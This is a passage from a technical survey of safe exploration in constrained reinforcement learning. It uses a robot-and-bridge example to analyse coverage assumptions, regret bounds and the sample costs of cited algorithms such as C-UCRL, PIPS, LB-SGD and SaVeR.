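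The method is a form of Q-learning, which has no transition model. Instead, it keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Because the agent never sees an unsafe transition, nothing in its data marks an untried action as dangerous, and its estimates may make that action look good. Lim and colleagues therefore penalise departures from the behaviour policy. The learned policy is

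$$
\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\tilde\pi_b(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}}{\sum_{a'} \tilde\pi_b(a' \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a')/\lambda}} ,
$$

where $\tilde\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy with a little probability spread evenly over all actions, including those it never takes. A large $\lambda$ keeps the learned policy close to the behaviour policy, and a small one favours the actions with the highest estimates.

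The first test of the method used FrozenLake, a game in which the agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid of ice with holes in it. The game has 16 states and four actions, and the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. One behaviour policy, written by hand, never takes an action that leads into a hole. Another imitates recorded safe runs. With each of them, the agent learned a policy that reached the goal more often than the behaviour policy did. Ordinary Q-learning with the same behaviour policies also outperformed them, but it learned more slowly and varied more between the five random seeds. The random behaviour policy was therefore enough for learning to succeed, and the penalty made learning faster and steadier.

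At the end of training, both methods still valued the unsafe pairs at zero because the agent had never visited them. In FrozenLake, zero is a safe default because no value can be lower. If each step earned −1 until the agent reached the goal, ordinary Q-learning would give negative values to the pairs it had visited, and an untried step into a hole, still valued at zero, would look better than all of them.

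In the second test, CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 500 steps and earns 1 per step. An episode ends early if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, and the paper counts any tilt beyond 9 degrees as unsafe. The behaviour policies imitate a conventional feedback controller, either directly or from recordings of its safe runs. Lim and colleagues tried six variants:

| Actions | Source of the behaviour policy | Variants | Result |
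|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | Controller | 1 | Optimal performance |
| Left or right | Recorded safe runs | 1 | Optimal performance |
| Continuous force | Controller | 2 | Stable learning |
| Continuous force | Recorded safe runs | 2 | Overly cautious, low reward |

The paper attributes the weak results to an inaccurate estimate of the behaviour policy. Some of the other methods did better there by extrapolating beyond the data, which the paper's method avoids. Among policies that kept the pole up for nearly 500 steps, those learned by the paper's method had the lowest share of unsafe episodes in almost every variant. But they were not perfectly safe, and the guarantee for training is weaker than the stated standard. The paper calls the assumption that the behaviour policy stays among safe states "primarily conceptual" and allows a small probability of leaving them in practice.

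If $q$ is above zero, the robot cannot cross the bridge under a behaviour policy that never enters the state "fallen". If there were several safe roads, the robot could learn which was best, but it would still learn nothing about the bridge. The method lets the agent keep learning inside the region that the designer has marked as safe, but not about actions that could take it outside that region.

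### New states by chance

An agent can also reach new states by chance. Bertsekas notes that inadequate exploration is most acute when transitions involve little or no randomness, because a policy then reaches few states from a given start. If wind blows the robot off the road and onto a side track in one episode out of a hundred, the robot reaches the track about 100 times in 10,000 episodes. These visits add no risk to the baseline, because the baseline's expected cost already includes any harm the robot suffers there.

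The robot reaches the side track by chance, but its policy determines what it does there. If it always turns back, it gets about 100 samples of turning back and none of going on.

Chance helps more when the agent can apply what it learns in one situation to others. Slivkins and colleagues show that a greedy learner succeeds if it meets varied enough situations and rewards are a linear function of known features. If the learner can assume only that rewards vary smoothly, it fails in almost all cases. An agent that keeps a separate count for every state-action pair assumes even less about how pairs are related.

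### When missing data do no harm

A baseline policy can already be optimal. If the bridge earned 0.3 instead of 1, the road would be the best policy for every $q$, and a robot that never left it would have no regret. But the robot would collect the same data on the road in either case, so unless it already knew the bridge's reward, its choice would be optimal only by chance. Making a hundred crossings to find out would lose 10 units of reward in total if the bridge earned 0.3, whereas staying on the road for 10,000 episodes loses 6,000 if the bridge earns 1 and $q = 0.05$. This comparison does not address whether the robot could make those crossings safely.

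Some pairs have no data because no policy can reach them. The robot is always in the state "start" at step 1 and never at step 2, so six of its 12 counts remain at zero whatever it does. These pairs have zero visitation probability under every policy, so by the value-difference lemma, errors in their estimates add nothing to the error in any policy's estimated value.

In an unfamiliar environment, an agent cannot at first tell a state that is impossible to reach from one that its policies have not reached yet. If its planner adds bonuses for missing data, the agent may spend many episodes on state-action pairs that might lead to an unreached state, until it has enough data on those pairs to conclude that they almost never do.

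## Which state-action pairs have to be visited

Even among the pairs that some policy can reach, a planner rarely needs data on every one. What it needs depends on what it has to compute, and researchers work with three standards of coverage:

| Standard | Pairs that need data | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Full coverage | Every pair | An accurate model of the whole environment |
| Reachable coverage | Every pair that some policy reaches with more than a negligible probability | A good policy for any reward function, even one chosen after exploration |
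| Relevant coverage | Pairs that good policies, or plausible rivals to them, reach | A good policy for one reward function, or low regret |

The robot at the ravine cannot have full coverage, because it can visit only six of the 12 state-action pairs. Reachable coverage requires enough visits to all six. These include both actions in the state "fallen", so the robot would have to fall many times. Relevant coverage requires data only on the bridge.

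### Full coverage

Zheng and Ratliff (2020), in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, propose C-UCRL, an algorithm that stays within its cost limits while it learns and relies on data from every state-action pair. The agent knows the transition model and has to learn only the average reward and cost of each pair, like a Mars rover that knows how it will move but not how hazardous each place is. The robot has the reverse problem, since it knows the cost of a fall but not its probability. C-UCRL's agent never restarts. An "episode" in the paper is just a stretch of learning, and rewards and costs are long-run averages per step.

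In stretch $k$, the agent follows its baseline policy for $h$ steps and updates its estimates. It then adds the confidence radius to every estimated reward and cost, solves the linear programme with these raised numbers, and follows the resulting policy for $(k-1)h$ steps. With high probability the true costs are below the raised ones, so every policy it runs is safe. The loss of reward per step, compared with the best safe policy, is at most

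$$
2\left(\frac{2\alpha m}{\beta}+1\right)\sum_{s,a}\sqrt{\frac{L_k}{2\max\{1,N_k(s,a)\}}} .
$$

Here $m$ is the number of cost limits and $L_k$ is a logarithm. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the extra reward and cost per step of the best safe policy, compared with a more cautious one. The sum gives every pair the same weight. With 100 pairs and 10,000 steps, $L_k$ is about 37, so a single untried pair contributes more than 4 to the sum. This makes the bound useless, because no policy can lose more than 1 per step.

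C-UCRL returns to the baseline in every stretch to keep the bound small, and the proof assumes that the baseline visits each pair in at least a fraction $\rho > 0$ of its steps. Zheng and Ratliff derive this from the assumption that the baseline can get from any state to any other, but that assumption guarantees only that the baseline visits every state. If the baseline never takes some action, the pairs with that action have frequency zero, so a positive $\rho$ is a separate assumption.

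The resulting regret over $T$ steps is of order $T^{3/4}$, ignoring logarithms. After $K$ stretches the agent has taken about $hK^2/2$ steps, but only $hK$ of them with the baseline. The guaranteed count of each pair therefore grows as $\sqrt T$ and its radius shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$. A loss of that size at each of $T$ steps adds up to $T^{3/4}$, which is about 31,600 for a million steps, ignoring constants. Using the baseline more often, for about $T^{2/3}$ of the steps, would lower the regret to order $T^{2/3}$, or 10,000, because both the reward lost by running the baseline and the loss from wide radii would be of that order.

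The regret theorem has a condition on $\delta$ that appears to be the wrong way round in the preprint. The proof guarantees each pair at least $(k-1)\zeta$ visits, where

$$
\zeta = \rho h - \sqrt{72\,\xi\rho h\,\Lambda}, \qquad \Lambda = \ln\frac{\varphi SAK}{\delta} .
$$

The mixing time $\xi$ is roughly how many steps the baseline takes to forget where it started, and $\varphi$ depends on the starting state. The printed condition is $\delta \le \varphi SAK e^{-\rho h/(288\xi)}$, which is the same as $\Lambda \ge \rho h/(288\xi)$. It makes the square root at least $\rho h/2$, so $\zeta$ is at most $\rho h/2$ and may even be negative. The proof then needs $\zeta$ to be at least $\rho h/2$. Reversing the inequality repairs this step, and the condition becomes a minimum length for each run of the baseline:

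$$
h \ \ge\ \frac{288\,\xi\Lambda}{\rho} .
$$

With $\rho = 0.01$, a mixing time of ten steps and $\Lambda = 14$, each run has to last about four million steps. The constants are worst-case, and Zheng and Ratliff themselves choose $h$ by a rule of thumb based on the mixing time.

The need for full coverage comes more from the proof than from the problem. Partway through the proof, each pair's radius is weighted by how often a particular policy visits that pair, but Zheng and Ratliff then replace every weight with 1. With a single cost limit, keeping the weights would mean that only the pairs visited by the best safe policy, the cautious policy or the agent's current policy have to be covered.

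Full coverage was easy to achieve in the tests. In one, the agent chooses between two options, and the best safe policy takes the one with the higher reward 75 per cent of the time. The baseline picks each option half the time, so it soon tries both. In another, the agent can stay where it is or move around a ring of three states, and the baseline moves with probability 0.2.

Liu and Brunskill (2018), in *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient*, examine when random actions are enough. They use the covering length, which is the number of steps an exploring policy needs to visit every state-action pair at least once with probability one half, from any starting point. One favourable condition for a random walk is that every move has an opposite move with the same probability, as in most grid worlds. The chance of being in the least visited state is then not much smaller than one over the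 number of pairs. A fall into a ravine violates this condition because it has no opposite move. Their counterexample is a chain of states that a random walk takes exponentially long to cross, like the corridor of doors.

### Reachable coverage

A designer may want to collect data before settling on a reward function. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) study an agent that first explores without any reward. It then receives a reward function, possibly chosen by an adversary, and must compute a near-optimal policy from the data it already has. They point out that designers often adjust rewards by trial and error, including in constrained problems, and that exploring again after each change wastes data.

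Such an agent cannot know in advance which states will matter, but it can ignore those that are almost impossible to reach. Jin and colleagues call a state significant at step $h$ if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least $\sigma$. For an accuracy of $\varepsilon$, they set $\sigma = \varepsilon/(2SH^2)$. There are $SH$ combinations of state and step, and the agent can collect at most $H$ more reward from any of them, so all the insignificant ones together can change a policy's value by at most $SH \times \sigma \times H = \varepsilon/2$. With ten states, ten steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent can ignore a state at a given step if every policy has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of reaching it then.

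The algorithm takes each combination of state and step in turn and invents a reward of 1 for being there and 0 for everything else. An ordinary learning algorithm then finds policies that reach the target about as often as possible. The agent changes these policies so that they choose at random among all actions at the target. Finally, it collects its data by picking one of the stored policies at random for each episode. If $\mu_h(s,a)$ is the resulting chance of visiting a pair, then for every significant state and every policy $\pi$,

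$$
\frac{w_h^\pi(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)} \ \le\ 2SAH .
$$

The agent picks a policy meant for this target with probability $1/(SH)$. On average, such a policy reaches the target at least half as often as the best policy does, and it then takes the right action with probability $1/A$.

The number of episodes this takes grows with $S^2A/\varepsilon^2$, and Jin and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this dependence, apart from logarithmic factors and lower-order terms. Learning for a single known reward takes fewer episodes by a factor of $S$. Suppose the agent can move from one state to many others, all about equally likely. With a single reward function, the agent only needs to learn which action leads to the higher average reward. If the reward can be anything, it may be high on any group of next states, so the agent needs to learn nearly the whole distribution over them. The proof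 places many such states at the ends of a branching tree and uses rewards that lead the agent to each in turn.

Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, settle how the minimum depends on the horizon when transitions can differ from step to step. It is of order $S^2AH^3/\varepsilon^2$, which an earlier algorithm already achieves up to logarithmic factors. They also study an easier task in which the reward comes from a fairly small set fixed in advance. For this task, their algorithm's bound has a main term of order $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ and an extra term of order $S^2AH^4/\varepsilon$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the main term is larger only if $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(SH)$, which is 0.005 for 20 states and ten steps. The best earlier method had a much larger extra term, so with the same states and steps and four actions, $\varepsilon$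 had to be below about two billionths.

Ridel and Cohen also show that, in principle, a single policy can collect data for all the others. It maximises the sum of the logarithms of its visitation probabilities, which falls towards minus infinity if the policy neglects any pair. If $\mu^*$ denotes its visitation probabilities, every policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$
\sum_{h,s,a}\frac{w_h^\pi(s,a)}{\mu_h^*(s,a)} \ \le\ SAH .
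$$

A pair is rare in the data only if every other policy also visits it rarely. But the agent needs the transition model to compute the policy that collects this data, so the algorithm approaches that policy by trial and error.

None of these methods has a cost limit. For the robot, one of Jin and colleagues' targets would be the state "fallen", and the policy most likely to reach it takes the bridge every time. Under a cost limit, a pair can count as reachable only if some safe policy reaches it, and visiting it may take more episodes. If $q = 0.5$, a safe policy takes the bridge with probability at most 0.2, so collecting the 738 crossings calculated from Hoeffding's inequality requires at least 3,690 episodes on average.

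### Known and unknown states

An older approach sets a fixed number of visits, $m$, after which the data are good enough, and calls a state "known" once the agent has tried every action in it at least $m$ times. This idea is central to E³ (Explicit Explore or Exploit), which Kearns and Singh published in 2002.

E³ plans with the known states and treats all the others as a single absorbing state. Let $G$ be the largest total reward the agent could earn in its planning period. If the best policy leaves the known states with probability below $\varepsilon/G$, the agent loses at most $\varepsilon$ by staying among them, so it can exploit. Otherwise, some policy reaches an unknown state with at least that probability, and the agent can explore by following it. In an unknown state, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there, a rule called balanced wandering. States that are too hard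 to reach can remain unknown forever.

A similar algorithm, RMAX, becomes a reward-free explorer if it receives a reward of 1 in unknown states and 0 in known ones. Jin and colleagues analyse this version, which according to Ridel and Cohen takes on the order of $H^{11}S^2A/\varepsilon^3$ episodes. With ten steps per episode and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is a billion times the current best rate, ignoring constants and logarithms.

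Balanced wandering does not account for cost. A safe extension of E³ adds an escape policy that returns to the known states as quickly as possible. In unknown states, the planner assumes that every step has the maximum cost and that the transitions are the worst ones consistent with the data. The agent wanders until the cost so far plus the worst-case cost of escaping is within one step's maximum cost of its exploration budget, and then it escapes. Among known states, the planner lowers the budget by $2\varepsilon$ to allow for errors in the model.

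This is safe only if an escape exists under every plausible transition model. If the agent has no data on a state and no prior knowledge of it, then under one plausible model it stays there whatever it does. An episodic agent gets out when the episode ends, so it can incur at most the maximum cost on each remaining step. For the robot, the worst case is still 1, ten times its budget.

The definition of a known state is also awkward when some actions are dangerous. The starting state stays unknown until the robot has crossed the bridge $m$ times, even if the robot has taken the road 10,000 times. A separate threshold for each state-action pair would let the planner use the data on the road in the meantime.

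### Relevant coverage

An agent with one reward function and no cost limit can have low regret and still leave many reachable pairs almost unvisited. Suppose it uses an optimistic planner, which raises its estimates enough that its computed value for the chosen policy is at least the true value of the best policy. The loss in an episode is then at most the planner's overestimate of the chosen policy's value. By the value-difference lemma, this overestimate depends only on the pairs that the chosen policy visits. If the policy is poor, the agent must have had little data on some of those pairs, and it has now collected more.

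Each visit to a pair therefore adds at most about $1/\sqrt N$ to the regret, multiplied by a factor that depends on the horizon and some logarithms. If the agent visits the pair $n$ times in all, these terms add up to

$$
1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt2} + \dots + \frac{1}{\sqrt n} \ \le\ 2\sqrt n .
$$

There are $SAH$ separate counts, and $K$ episodes contain $KH$ visits. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$
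2\sum_{h,s,a}\sqrt{N_h(s,a)} \ \le\ 2\sqrt{SAH \cdot KH} ,
$$

which grows as $\sqrt K$. A pair with no visits adds nothing to the left-hand side. The two sides are equal when all pairs have the same number of visits, so even coverage is actually the worst case for this bound.

C-UCRL's bound also contains $1/\sqrt N$, but it sums the current radii of all pairs, visited or not. The table compares the two sums for 100 pairs and 10,000 visits, leaving out the constants and counting each untried pair as 1.

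| Distribution of visits | Sum over all pairs, as in C-UCRL | Sum over all visits, as in regret |
|---|---|---|
| 100 visits to each pair | 10 | at most 2,000 |
| 2,500 visits to each of four pairs | about 96 | at most 400 |

The agent cannot choose four state-action pairs and visit only those. An optimistic planner skips the other 96 only if no plausible model makes them worth visiting.

This argument fails when the agent must also be pessimistic about cost. The best safe policy may then look unsafe, and the planner may choose a policy whose computed value is lower than the best policy's true value. The loss now depends partly on pairs that the best policy visits and the agent does not. With no data on the bridge, the robot can safely take it with probability at most 0.1. If $q = 0.05$, the robot should take the bridge every time, so it loses 0.54 per episode until it has crossed often enough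 to establish that the bridge is sound. How quickly it can do this depends on the slack, which is why bounds for safe learners often contain the slack or the Slater constant.

Low regret is not the same as finding the best policy quickly. Kone and Jamieson (2026), in *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes*, study an agent, again without a cost limit, that explores freely and has to name the best policy with an error probability of at most $\delta$. A rival model is one in which the truly best policy is no longer optimal. The agent has to rule out every rival, so what counts is how much its data distinguish the true model from the rival that is hardest to exclude:

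$$
\Gamma = \max_{w}\ \min_{\text{rivals}}\ \sum_{h,s,a} w_h(s,a)\, D_h(s,a) .
$$

Here $D_h(s,a)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models at that pair, which measures how much evidence one visit gives on average. Visiting a pair where the true model and the rival agree does not help rule out that rival. The maximum is over the visitation probabilities that policies can achieve. Any reliable method needs at least $\ln(1/(2.4\delta))/\Gamma$ episodes on average.

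The same reasoning applies to the robot if it knows that $q$ is either 0.05 or 0.5. When the bridge is sound, each crossing gives 0.495 units of evidence on average. For $\delta = 0.05$ the robot needs 2.12 units, which takes at least 4.3 crossings on average. That many crossings take 4.3 episodes if the robot always takes the bridge, and about 43 if it takes the bridge with probability 0.1, which is safe for either value of $q$.

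In one of Kone and Jamieson's test environments, an agent can keep regret low and still be slow to identify the best policy. At the start of an episode, the best action usually keeps the agent away from a group of side states but occasionally leads to one of them. Other actions go straight to a chosen side state but earn less. To identify the best policy, the agent has to learn what to do in every side state. If the best action leads to a particular side state once in a thousand episodes, collecting 100 visits takes about 100,000 episodes with that action and only 100 with the direct one. An agent that minimises regret still avoids the direct action, because it earns less and a mistake in such a rare state hardly affects average reward.

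Kone and Jamieson's algorithm, PIPS, looks for useful pairs directly. Before each episode, it computes the best policy under the current estimates, then draws random models that fit the data reasonably well until it finds one in which another policy is better. The exploring policy receives an artificial reward for visiting pairs on which this model and the current estimates differ. PIPS outperformed the algorithms it was compared with by the widest margin in the environment with the side states. The proof that it is optimal assumes a unique best policy and applies in the limit of very small $\delta$. A designer who would accept a slightly worse policy could ignore the rarest side states.

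Even PIPS sometimes explores beyond the relevant pairs. In episode $t$, with probability $t^{-\gamma}$, it picks a state, action and step at random and tries to reach that combination. This protects against wrong early estimates that steer the agent away from the data that would correct them. The random targets take up a shrinking share of episodes, about 200 of the first 10,000 if $\gamma = 0.5$ and about 16 if $\gamma = 0.9$. But a random target may be dangerous, so a safe learner would have to keep these visits within its budget too.

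### Coverage by assumption

C-UCRL's $\rho$ is one example of coverage that a method takes for granted. Assumptions of this kind are harder to recognise in methods that have no transition model. Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A Safe Exploration Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, apply an algorithm called LB-SGD, which adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a policy in small steps and keeps every policy within the cost limits while it learns. Their setting has no fixed horizon, and later rewards and costs count for less. With one cost limit, the algorithm tries to maximise

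$$
V_r^{\pi_\theta} + \eta \ln\big(C - V_c^{\pi_\theta}\big) .
$$

The logarithm falls toward minus infinity as the cost approaches the budget, so it acts as a barrier. With $q$ known to be 0.5 and $\eta = 0.01$, the robot would take the bridge with probability 0.183 instead of the limit of 0.2, leaving about 0.008 of its budget unused. A smaller $\eta$ brings the probability closer to 0.2.

Ni and Kamgarpour prove that LB-SGD finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best using on the order of $\varepsilon^{-6}$ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore takes 64 times as many samples. Staying safe during learning increases the number of samples by a factor of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ compared with a leading method that may violate the constraint while it learns.

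The proof assumes a relaxed form of "Fisher non-degeneracy". The Fisher information matrix measures how much the probabilities of the agent's actions change when its parameters change, averaged over the pairs it visits:

$$
F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\ \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a\mid s)^{\top}\Big] .
$$

In its standard form, the condition sets a positive lower limit on the eigenvalues of this matrix for every $\theta$. Suppose the robot has a single parameter and takes the bridge with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The matrix is then the number $p(1-p)$. A lower limit of 0.05 keeps $p$ between about 0.053 and 0.947, so the robot must sometimes cross the bridge. The condition rules out the baseline, which always takes the road, and the best policy for $q = 0.05$, which always takes the bridge.

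The proof also assumes a bounded "transfer error", which roughly means that what the agent learns from the pairs it visits now must remain accurate enough on the pairs the best policy would visit. This is another assumption about coverage, although it is not stated in terms of visit counts.

*Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests LB-SGD on simulated robots that have to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. In these tests, LB-SGD gets its estimates from a learned model of the environment, and according to the paper, errors in this model can bias them. The barrier keeps the cost predicted by the model away from the limit, so the model needs accurate data on the state-action pairs that determine the cost.

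Without such a model, the agent has to estimate from its own runs how a change in $\theta$ would affect reward and cost. If $p$ started at one in a million, the robot would cross the bridge once in a million episodes on average. Until the first crossing, those estimates would contain no information about $q$.

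## How a known safe policy with spare budget makes exploration possible

The robot has to make its first crossing while it has no information about $q$, so no estimate can show that this crossing is safe. The assurance has to come from prior knowledge that the road is safe and leaves part of the budget unused.

### Why the agent must know something in advance

*Learning When Not to Learn* describes the difficulty as the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions, one with unbounded reward and one with unbounded loss, and no information about which is which. It can only guess, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

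The problem remains when the stakes are small. Suppose the robot no longer has a road and must choose between two unmarked bridges, one that never collapses and one that always does. The budget is still 0.1. If the robot takes the left bridge with probability $p$, its expected cost is $p$ if the left bridge is the bad one and $1-p$ if the right one is. Staying within budget requires $p \le 0.1$ in the first environment and $p \ge 0.9$ in the second, and no value of $p$ satisfies both. Even if the robot draws $p$ at random, its first policy is over budget with probability at least one half in at least one of the two environments.

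In both environments, the policy of always taking the good bridge is safe and uses none of the budget, so the Slater constant is still 0.1. The robot can know this number and still be stuck, because it does not know which policy achieves it. This is why Liu, Zhou and colleagues could guarantee only a bounded total violation for an agent in that position, while an agent that knows a safe policy from the start can avoid violations altogether.

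Other kinds of prior knowledge also make safe exploration possible. The designer can tell the agent exactly what is unsafe, or a mentor can answer its questions. An agent with a known safe policy needs neither, as long as violations are bounded and it knows how much of the safety budget that policy leaves unused.

*Learning When Not to Learn* also considers unbounded losses. In its model, the agent sees an input in each round and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward for committing is positive on a perfectly familiar input and changes at a limited rate as inputs become less familiar. If very strange inputs are common enough, an agent that always commits in the first round can have an infinite expected loss, and so can one that commits with any fixed positive probability, however small.

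A second theorem concerns an agent that sees only unfamiliar inputs. Suppose there are 10,000 rounds, and committing either earns 1 every time or loses 9,999 every time. An agent that commits even once could lose 9,999, and one that never commits could miss out on 10,000, so no algorithm can keep its regret small in both cases.

### Spending the slack at random

With a bound and a known slack, the agent can explore by tossing a weighted coin. Suppose no episode can cost more than $B$ and the baseline's expected cost is $C_b$. Before each episode, the agent tosses the coin. With probability $p$ it runs some other policy, about which it may know nothing at all, and otherwise it runs the baseline. Its expected cost is at most $pB + (1-p)C_b$, which stays within the budget $C$ if

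$$
p \ \le\ \frac{C - C_b}{B - C_b} .
$$

The numerator is the slack. The limit does not depend on the transition model. It also holds with certainty, without the usual failure probability $\delta$, because it does not rest on any estimates.

For the robot, $B = 1$, because it can fall at most once per episode. The road costs 0, so $p = 0.1$, and the 738 crossings that Hoeffding's inequality required take 7,380 episodes on average. If the road had an expected cost of 0.05, the limit on $p$ would be $0.05/0.95 = 1/19$, and the same crossings would take about 14,000 episodes. The worst-case cost is usually higher in longer episodes. With ten steps that can each cost 1, a baseline that costs 0 and a slack of 0.1, the agent can explore in only one episode out of a hundred.

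The agent must not overestimate its slack. If the robot estimated the road's cost as 0 when it was really 0.05, it would cross the bridge in one episode out of ten. If the bridge always collapsed, the robot's expected cost would then be $0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.145$.

Under the coin toss, the agent visits any state-action pair with at least $p$ times the probability it would have under the exploring policy alone. As long as the slack is positive, an episode-wise constraint therefore slows coverage, but a safe policy can still reach every pair that some policy can reach. For example, Jin and colleagues' reward-free explorer could run its policies only in episodes where the coin toss selects exploration, and with $p = 0.1$ it would need about ten times as many episodes. With a budget of 0, $p$ is also 0 and the robot never learns about the bridge.

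### The objection from the single fall

The calculation averages over the coin toss, but in any one episode the robot either crosses the bridge or does not. If $q = 0.5$, an episode in which the coin sends it to the bridge has an expected cost of 0.5, five times the budget. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, use this kind of coin toss in an algorithm called EpsMix. They acknowledge that the policy it selects for an episode may fall short of the required standard, and that their guarantee holds only when the randomness of the selection is taken into account.

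The risk also accumulates across episodes. With $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.5$, the robot falls in one episode in twenty on average, and its chance of getting through a hundred episodes without a fall is about 0.6 per cent. The episodic setting assumes that the robot starts again after each fall, but if the first fall destroys the robot, there are no later episodes to average over.

One defence of the coin toss is that a budget of 0.1 allows one fall in ten episodes on average, and the robot stays well below that. Stricter requirements would rule out the coin toss. A budget of 0 leaves no slack, and under a step-wise constraint, a harmless episode on the road cannot offset a dangerous step on the bridge.

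### What a small slack costs

The waiting time for a given number of crossings is roughly inversely proportional to the slack. Finding a policy that is both safe and nearly optimal can be even harder, because a small error in a policy's estimated cost can rule out most of its reward.

Suppose the robot can take a mountain pass that earns 1, or a road that earns nothing. The road has an expected cost of 0.09, so the slack is 0.01. The pass has an expected cost of either 0.10, which would let the robot always take it, or 0.11, which would let the robot take it only half the time. Until the robot can tell which is true, it can take the pass only half the time, so it loses half the reward if the true cost is 0.10. By the same measure of evidence as for the bridge with two possible values of $q$, telling the two cases apart with 95 per cent confidence takes at least 4,000 trips over the pass on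 average.

Now suppose the road has zero cost, so the slack is 0.1. The robot loses half the reward only if it cannot tell a cost of 0.1 from a cost of 0.2, and telling them apart takes at least 58 trips. With a tenth of the slack, it needs about 70 times as many trips. For smaller differences in cost, this ratio approaches 100, the square of ten.

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, prove a general version of this. Their agent can sample any state-action pair from a simulator, and only the policy it returns has to meet the constraint. If that policy may exceed the budget by $\varepsilon$, the agent needs about as many samples as it would without a constraint. If the policy must stay within the budget, the number of samples grows as $1/\zeta^2$, where $\zeta$ is the Slater constant, and in the worst case no method can avoid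 this. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, find the same dependence on $\zeta$ when rewards and costs are long-run averages.

The square comes from the safety margin. If the agent knows costs only to within $\Delta$, it has to aim for a cost of $C - \Delta$. Starting from the best safe policy, it can get there by running the safest policy with probability $\Delta/\zeta$, and this loses up to $H\Delta/\zeta$ of reward. To lose no more than $\varepsilon$, it needs $\Delta \le \varepsilon\zeta/H$. Without a strict constraint, an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Replacing $\varepsilon$ by $\varepsilon\zeta/H$ gives

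$$
\frac{SAH^3}{(\varepsilon\zeta/H)^2} = \frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2} .
$$

With ten steps and $\zeta = 0.1$, that is 10,000 times as many episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. These are worst-case figures, and the bridge is easier. With a smaller budget, the robot also takes the bridge less often, so an error in $q$ changes the cost of its policy less.

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, achieve this rate, up to logarithmic factors, for an agent that learns from its own episodes instead of a simulator. But their agent may violate the constraint while it learns. It plans with deliberately low cost estimates and partly compensates by lowering the budget by $\zeta\varepsilon/(2H)$. The paper bounds only the signed sum of its violations. The algorithm finally returns a mixture that picks uniformly at random among all the policies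 it has run. The mixture's expected cost is the average of their expected costs, so it can be within budget even if many of the early policies were not.

An agent that must also be safe during learning needs at least as many episodes in the worst case, since it faces the same task with an extra restriction. How many more it needs is less clear, but the regret bound of Bura and colleagues' DOPE algorithm, which is safe in every episode, gives an upper limit. Li and colleagues state this bound as $\sqrt{H^6S^2AK}/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the slack. Dividing by $K$ and setting the result equal to $\varepsilon$ gives $H^6S^2A/(\varepsilon^2\kappa^2)$ episodes. After that many episodes, the mixture of all the policies DOPE has run is safe and, on average, within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If the baseline is the safest policy, so that $\kappa = \zeta$, staying safe throughout multiplies the number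 of episodes needed by at most about $SH$, ignoring logarithms.

### When the most informative action is the unsafe one

The coin toss lets the agent reach every pair, but not necessarily in the proportions that are best for learning. Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak (2024), in *SaVeR*, study an agent that must estimate the reward a given target policy would earn. It knows the transitions but not the rewards, and it has a safe default policy. Each action also yields a constraint value, where higher is better. At every point in learning, the expected total of these values must be at least $1-\alpha$ times what the default policy would have collected.

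Their example of a problem that defeats every safe method has a single state and three actions:

| Action | Average constraint value | Variance of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Generous | $0.5 + \alpha$ | 0.001 |
| Noisy | 0 | 0.25 |

The noisy action needs by far the most samples because its reward varies the most, but it contributes nothing towards meeting the constraint. Let $\alpha = 0.1$, and suppose the target policy takes all three actions equally often. Without the constraint, the best plan uses about 89 per cent of the samples on the noisy action. With the constraint, the agent can use at most 25 per cent on it, even if it takes the generous action the rest of the time. The best safe plan has a mean squared error about 3.3 times that of the best unconstrained plan.

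Mukherjee and colleagues call this problem intractable, which is a strong word. The safe agent's error still falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of samples, as an unconstrained agent's does. But the safe agent cannot close the gap between the two errors at the rate of $n^{-3/2}$ that good unconstrained methods achieve.

To exclude such problems, Mukherjee and colleagues assume a "tractability condition", but as printed it does not exclude their own example. Let $x$ be the fraction by which the worst policy's constraint value falls short of the default's, and let $C_\sigma$ be a constant that depends on the reward variances. The condition then simplifies to

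$$
\sqrt n \ \ge\ \frac{x}{C_\sigma x - \alpha} .
$$

In the example, the worst policy always takes the noisy action, so $x = 1$. Any large enough $n$ then meets the condition if $\alpha$ is below $C_\sigma$. Under the formula, a smaller $\alpha$ also requires fewer samples, which is the opposite of what is stated in the accompanying text.

The SaVeR algorithm runs the default policy whenever a cautious estimate of its running total is too low. Otherwise, it explores broadly in the first $\sqrt K$ episodes and then favours actions with noisy rewards. Its error approaches that of the best safe plan at the $n^{-3/2}$ rate. This comparison is fair, but it leaves out the factor of 3.3 due to the safety requirement itself.

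### Keeping close to the baseline's reward

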